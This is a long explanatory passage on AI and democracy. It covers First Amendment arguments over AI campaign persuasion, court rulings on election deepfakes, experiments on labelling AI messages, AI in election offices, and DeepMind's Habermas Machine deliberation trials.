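An American law against Clogger would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Fung and Lessig see no reason to extend that protection automatically to machines. They write that the country might choose to give machines rights, but should base that decision on today's problems and not assume that James Madison's views in 1789 were meant for AI.

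Lessig had made the legal argument two years earlier. *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants* (Lessig, 2021) argued that constitutional protection should not reach sufficiently sophisticated machine speech. A replicant is an artificial human in the film *Blade Runner*. Lessig's test is whether a person programmed the substance of the speech in advance. On this view, a bot that repeats a candidate's approved answers, as the bots of 2026 mostly do, still conveys human speech, but Clogger's messages would fall outside the First Amendment because it would devise strategies that nobody in the campaign had thought of.

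Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They agree that AI programs have no rights of their own, and they find it hard to say whether a company has a right to output it could not predict. Their argument rests mainly on the rights and interests of the people who receive the output. American courts have protected foreign propaganda partly because Americans have a right to read it, and readers have an interest in Aristotle's work although he is dead. If a state banned AI output about abortion or climate change, people would lose arguments they might have found useful, regardless of who or what wrote them.

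Lessig points to *Bluman v. FEC*, a 2011 case in which a court upheld a ban on campaign spending by certain noncitizens. Americans would have heard the speech the money paid for, so the presence of listeners cannot protect all political speech by itself. Volokh and colleagues answer that the case rests on special rules about foreigners taking part in government, including election campaigns. That answer is a stronger defense for an ordinary chatbot than for Clogger, which is built to take part in election campaigns.

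But Clogger's client would be an American campaign, which has full rights to speak and to use tools to do so. Volokh and colleagues compare AI to a video camera, which the First Amendment protects because people use it to make material they can share. Lessig would have to show that a campaign that only tells the machine to win contributes too little for the messages to count as its own. Volokh and colleagues warn that judging how much a human contributed leads to "murky line-drawing", and a court might well avoid the question by protecting everything.

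Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, while *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that the First Amendment applies to them, partly because courts already protect corporate speech.

No court has settled the matter. The closest ruling came in May 2025, in a mother's lawsuit against the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech. FIRE, a free speech group, reports this in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and considers her analysis cursory. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

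### Rulings on election deepfakes

States have lost most of the election cases over deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made fakes of real people. In *Kohls v Bonta*, decided in August 2025, Judge John Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections. He still struck down a law that let people sue over deceptive AI-made election content, because the state could have pursued that interest while restricting speech less. The law exempted satire only if it carried a label, and Mendez found that the law both censored and compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025).

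A federal judge in Hawaii, Shanlyn Park, struck down a similar state law in January 2026. *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes her ruling at length. The law banned distributing deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or "changing the voting behavior of voters", unless the media carried a disclaimer. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as any others. Park found that the state could have tried rebutting false claims, teaching people to spot fakes, or enforcing its existing laws on defamation and election fraud. She also found the law too vague, because speakers had to guess whether they were creating a forbidden risk.

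Minnesota's deepfake ban is still in force, but that is little evidence that it is constitutional. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court refused in February 2026 to suspend the ban because the state legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask.

Montana chose a milder rule, which applies in the 60 days before an election. It requires disclaimers on AI-made advertisements that aim to damage a candidate or party, or otherwise deceive voters. In September 2026 a federal judge found that this rule too probably violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Her order blocked enforcement against only the plaintiffs, a former legislator and a political committee. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad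 law*, reports that they planned to use AI-generated advertisements in that autumn's legislative races.

These rulings don't settle whether a law on Clogger would survive, because Clogger need not fake anybody's face or voice. But Park's objection to vagueness would apply to any law against machines that "influence voters", because all campaigning is meant to do that. A rule that defined more clearly what it covers, such as automated political messages that no human has approved, would have a better chance. Even then, a court might strike it down for regulating speech by its content, because it singles out political messages.

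### Telling voters that a machine is speaking

Fung and Lessig describe disclosure as a smaller and constitutionally safer step. At a minimum, a message would state that AI generated it and which campaign paid for it. Their stronger version would also tell the voter that she received the message because Clogger predicted it would make her more likely to vote for its client.

Volokh and colleagues think some disclosure rules for AI may be constitutional, as they are for corporate speech. They note that disclosure gives listeners more information, which fits well with a right that belongs to listeners. The Montana and Hawaii rulings show that judges will not accept every disclaimer, but both laws required disclaimers on messages with particular content. A rule requiring every campaign bot to identify itself, whatever its message, would be easier to defend.

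Some rules of this kind exist. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to influence someone's vote while misleading them about whether it is a bot. The law applies to automated accounts online, so it may not cover the text messages campaigns now send. The EU's AI Act requires chatbot makers to let people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Amendments to the Act changed some of the transparency rules, but its general application date remained 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026).

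Labelling the messages as AI-generated probably won't make them much less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't mention an author to the rest. Nearly 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it. On average the messages raised support by 9.74 percentage points, and the AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. Given the margin of error, the label could still cut the effect by up to about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the total.

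Older people were an exception, responding about 3 points less to messages labeled as AI-written than to those labeled as human-written. Gallegos and colleagues chose issues that few people had firm views on, and their label called the AI an expert. A label might work differently on a message attacking someone's preferred candidate.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. But an argument can change people's minds even if they rate it poorly, so this does not contradict the finding on policy support. In another experiment, disclosure made little difference when the AI had matched its message to the reader's personality, which is closer to what Clogger would do.

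Telling voters which campaign is behind a message may matter more than telling them that AI wrote it, because a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. Disclosure would also let voters decide whether to reply, which experiments on a single message cannot measure.

The stronger disclaimer would include a figure such as 0.0002 percent. That figure would be close to a guess, because Clogger could not measure effects that small. A more honest label could state that a machine chose the message to win the recipient's vote, and list the personal data the machine used.

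## AI in participation and deliberation, and who chooses what AI is built

*Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (Flanigan, Foos and colleagues, 2026), Fung's broadest work on AI, covers campaigns, election administration, social movements and deliberation among citizens. It presents the joint conclusions of Fung and his three co-authors.

They take their method from labour economics. Economists who study automation often split a job into tasks and ask whether a machine can take over each task, help a person do it, or make no difference to it. In a campaign, for example, a language model might write the leaflets and help an organiser choose which streets to canvass, but not affect whether anyone opens the door.

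Flanigan and colleagues conclude that AI lets campaigns produce material faster and can persuade people better than traditional methods, which fits the experiments with chatbots. Election offices have adopted little AI. Language models tend to "hallucinate", or make things up, which restricts them to back-office work. Social movements can use AI to mobilise people in hostile environments. The pioneering examples of AI in deliberation are vTaiwan, a public consultation process in Taiwan, and Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine.

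AI could let more people take part in politics, but it could also give more control to technology platforms and wealthy groups. Flanigan and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on regulation, competition, political leadership and how organisations adopt AI, as well as on what the technology can do. Fung's Chicago research is consistent with this argument, since the Traxton beat made better decisions after a new chair changed the procedure.

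### Election offices and movements

AI could speed up a lot of dull work in election offices, such as checking political parties' invoices and consolidating voter rolls. Nearly one in three electoral authorities already use AI in some form, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Electoral Authorities Need an AI Framework*. The main principle in the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Case Studies for Election Officials* (2026) is that AI should "augment, not replace, human judgment".

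Using AI for back-office work can still do harm. Georgetown McCourt School of Public Policy's *Bringing AI to the Ballot Box* gives the example of an office that uses AI to find voter records with missing information, then writes to those voters to verify their citizenship. The school warns that this violates federal law. Data entry errors are very common in voter records, so some of the letters would go to eligible voters, who might feel intimidated or face challenges to their right to vote.

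Some officials also want to use AI to answer voters' questions. Stephen Richer, who used to oversee voter registration and early voting in Maricopa County, Arizona, now hosts a weekly podcast with Fung. In a July 2026 episode from the Ash Center, *An Optimistic Take on AI and Democracy*, Richer said that every election office had explored this use of AI over the past two years. He has been training a system on Arizona's statutes, its election procedures manual and old emails to voters. He is cautious because a wrong answer could disenfranchise somebody.

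Their guest was Bruce Schneier, the security expert, who has written a book with Nathan Sanders on how AI will change democracy. Schneier said that officials get so many messages that often either AI handles them or nobody does. That is a good argument for using AI on a legislator's mail, but a weaker one for using it to give voting information, because a voter who gets no answer may look it up, while one who gets a wrong answer may go to the wrong polling place.

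*How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025) summarises a December 2024 workshop of activists, social scientists and technologists at the Ash Center. One participant said that Russian activists had used AI to find likely ballot stuffing in polling-station video from 2018, and that the government then stopped releasing the footage. The participants wanted early training, a code of conduct, a network linking AI developers with movements, and research on whether the tools work. But they warned that relying too much on AI could cut short the messy discussions that movements depend on.

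### How the Habermas Machine works

Jürgen Habermas is a German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The machine that carries his name tries to help small groups find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. A round takes about 15 minutes:

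1. About five people each write a short paragraph, in private, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, judging by what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election, using a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
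5. The group members rank the leading drafts themselves, then privately criticise the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the group votes again.

The predictions in step 3 let the system test dozens of drafts without asking anyone to read them all. They also mean that a person whose views the model predicts badly has less influence on which drafts the group sees.

### What the trial found

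To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one person in each to mediate. They trained these mediators and offered them a generous bonus for each statement the group liked best. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs, and the researchers did not test professional mediators. The AI's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The AI had a clearer advantage in speed, writing a statement in seconds while the humans needed several minutes.

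The criticism stage seems to help. People preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64 and 68 percent of the time. To check whether they simply liked whatever came last, the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the new drafts came from a version of the machine that was not given the criticisms. People ranked the drafts that used the criticisms higher.

The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided, using the gap between the share of members who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed. A group split 80 to 20 scores 60, and an evenly split group scores zero. The score rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to four people in every hundred moving from the minority to the majority. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions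 did not change.

So reading other people's views was not enough to bring a group together. But any competent mediator might have the same effect as the AI, since opinions converged by a similar amount in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

A system that seeks approval could easily write for the majority. On average, 29 percent of a group's members were in the minority. By a computer measure of where each text stood on the issue, their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent after the criticisms. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

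The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects. After three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinion on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine does not check facts, so it could write a clear statement of a misinformed group's view without correcting the errors.

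### What the trial left out

Nothing depended on the statements, so participants had little reason to be dishonest. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) ask whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. A homeowner who wanted a slightly smaller building next door might claim to oppose it altogether, to pull the group's statement her way. They also ask whether the public would trust the machine in a political fight.

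Groups in the trial had at most five people. For 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues propose 100 virtual tables of ten, each at least twice the size of any group in the trial. The machine would produce a statement for each table, merge the tables ten at a time, and then merge the results. They worry that a statement 1,000 people can all approve may be too bland to be useful, and that it would be hard to check whether the machine had invented some of the opinions behind it.

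The machine's users may also not be deliberating in Fung's sense, which involves people giving reasons to one another. They give their reasons to a machine and read its summary. In Traxton, the wealthier residents changed their priorities when they had to defend them aloud to their neighbours, and the machine removes that pressure. But it would also have removed whatever had kept the poorer residents quiet the year before, so they might have raised the drug house sooner in a private first round.

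Fung's other two questions are who takes part and how much authority they have. The machine could make participation much cheaper, and the assembly showed that it works with a representative sample, not only with people recruited online. The statements had no authority, so they would do little for people whom officials already ignore.

### Temporary groups and lasting ones

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han (2025) think much of the research on AI and democracy addresses the wrong questions. In *AI and Democratic Publics*, they criticise its focus on the narrower kind of minipublic, in which randomly chosen people meet for a while, deliberate and go home. This model suits people who can set their interests aside. Most politics, they argue, is a contest between organised groups that have conflicting interests and will have to deal with each other again. The losers of an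 election accept the result partly because they may win a later one. People also work out what they want through the groups they belong to, and a machine that merges individual opinions does not account for this.

One of their examples is ISAIAH, a multi-faith coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, rural white workers, child-care centres and Black barbershops. When the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, ending the constitutional right to abortion, the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim members, its barbershop members and some of its rural members supported the ruling. The coalition could easily have split, but its former director says it survived because its members had practised working through their differences for years. The organisers, for instance, met for four hours every other Monday. In 2023 ISAIAH helped to pass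 a large package of social legislation, although its allies had only a one-seat majority in the state senate.

Doctors, patients and donor families argued for years over the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States before reaching a compromise that most of them could accept. Tessler and colleagues at DeepMind say this took 20 years, call the delay the only serious limitation, and hope that AI could make such consultations faster. Farrell and Han say it took ten, and they think the long argument gave the rival groups a sense of common purpose. If Farrell and Han are right, an AI that wrote the same compromise in 15 minutes might produce a text that nobody felt bound by.

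ISAIAH succeeded, but Farrell and Han admit that most such groups don't work as well. They also note that civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis to power. They call the Habermas Machine "something genuinely new in the world" and suggest that it might help organised groups with real interests find a common purpose. A coalition like ISAIAH would be a much harder test of the machine than five strangers discussing the voting age.

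Their criticism applies less to Fung's own work, because he also counts Chicago's beat meetings as minipublics, and those were regular gatherings of people with a stake in the outcome.

### What kind of AI to build

On the podcast, Richer asked Fung whether AI necessarily means the decline of democracy. "Not at all," Fung said, adding that he was sympathetic to many of Schneier's examples of AI helping democracy. One was Takahiro Anno, a Japanese software engineer who used AI to answer voters' questions when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. He came fifth out of more than 50 candidates and later won a seat in parliament. Another was CalMatters, a Californian news organisation that uses AI to flag oddities in politicians' speeches, votes and donations for journalists to investigate.

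Fung doesn't expect the benefits to come automatically. He cited *Power and Progress*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson describe how industrialisation brought injuries and child labour before public pressure spread the gains more widely. Fung thinks AI could follow the same path, and that this would be democratic in the long run, though messy. Schneier was not sure how much more disruption democracy could withstand.

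Earlier in the episode, Fung said the biggest democratic decision at stake may be what kind of AI to build. He thinks the main American goal is superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any person, and that the public has had little say in choosing it. He would prefer tools that make individuals better at what they choose to do, much as a bicycle does. Richer quoted Pew figures showing that only about a quarter of Americans think AI will have a positive effect on society, so it seems unlikely that a majority would have chosen the present course.

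Fung contrasted the American goal with a more practical Chinese one, which he summed up as "AI to deliver a pizza 10 minutes faster". He said this was not quite right, and some Chinese firms have goals that sound very American. Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, which makes Qwen, said in September 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his company is aiming for general, human-level AI. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits Fung's description better, since it is mostly about getting industry and public services to use AI.

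Fung also said he did not see a huge democracy problem in China over this choice. That is hard to reconcile with his remark, a little earlier, that China's problem is authoritarian control of AI. A government can choose popular uses for a technology without giving the public a say in the decision.

### Monopolies, money and public AI

Schneier replied that the lack of public control was a problem of money in politics rather than of AI. He wants reforms proposed long before chatbots, including ranked-choice voting and districts that elect several members. Fung called it "an imagination problem", because people first have to stop believing that AI can take only one form. They may both be right, since money helps explain why companies get their way, and a lack of imagination may explain why few voters ask for anything different.

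Schneier's main remedy for the technology industry is to end its monopolies so that companies have to compete. He would also stop companies from making money by spying on their users. Fung said the United States was very far from a competitive AI market. Schneier thinks competition may arrive anyway, because small, cheap models that anyone can download are becoming almost as good as the best ones. Fung called this only one possible future, because companies are spending heavily on data centres in the belief that much larger models will be much more intelligent.

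Schneier also wants public AI to exist alongside commercial models. Public AI means models that governments, universities or non-profits build without needing to make a profit. His example is Apertus, which Swiss universities released in 2025 with public funding. He said it was about a year behind the best models, and Fung agreed that it was far from the frontier. It may still be good enough for many everyday tasks, such as helping someone understand a mortgage contract.

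Public funding changes who owns a model and why they build it, but it doesn't by itself give citizens a say. A model designed by university researchers is still the work of experts on Fung's scale of who takes part. Government ownership of private companies has the same weakness. Richer mentioned that Donald Trump had proposed that the government take part-ownership of leading AI companies and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half. Schneier opposed both ideas and preferred a tax on the companies' energy use or on how much text their models process. A government that owned half of an AI company would also profit from what the company was already building, which would give it a reason not to interfere.

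### Models on laptops

Even a public that agreed on what it wanted might struggle to enforce its decision. Fung runs AI models on his laptop and has used them to write versions of 1980s video games. He said he did not know whether, a year later, someone could use a laptop model to hack into a hospital or design a virus. If so, he thought it would be "super hard to regulate because everybody's got one".

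Schneier was equally doubtful. He said that people can't get answers about Tiananmen Square from DeepSeek's model online but can when they download it, because the restrictions are in the software around the model. His explanation is too simple as a general rule, since developers also train restrictions into models. But people can retrain a model they have downloaded, so his worry still stands.

These limits matter more for dangerous uses than for Fung's question about what to build. The companies pursuing superintelligence need huge data centres, which are much easier for a government to find and regulate than laptops.

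Fung did not say on the podcast how the public should make the choice. His earlier work suggests that advice alone would achieve little, because people who benefit from the present arrangement can ignore it. A citizens' assembly on AI would need some control over things the companies want, such as public contracts or permission to build data centres. It would also have to work quickly. Patients and families did get a say in the kidney algorithm, but that took at least a decade, whereas Schneier said that in 12 months AI had gone from being unreliable at coding to handling large projects. The conclusions of an assembly that met only once would soon be out of date, so a standing body that kept revising its plans, as Chicago's beat meetings did, may be a better model.
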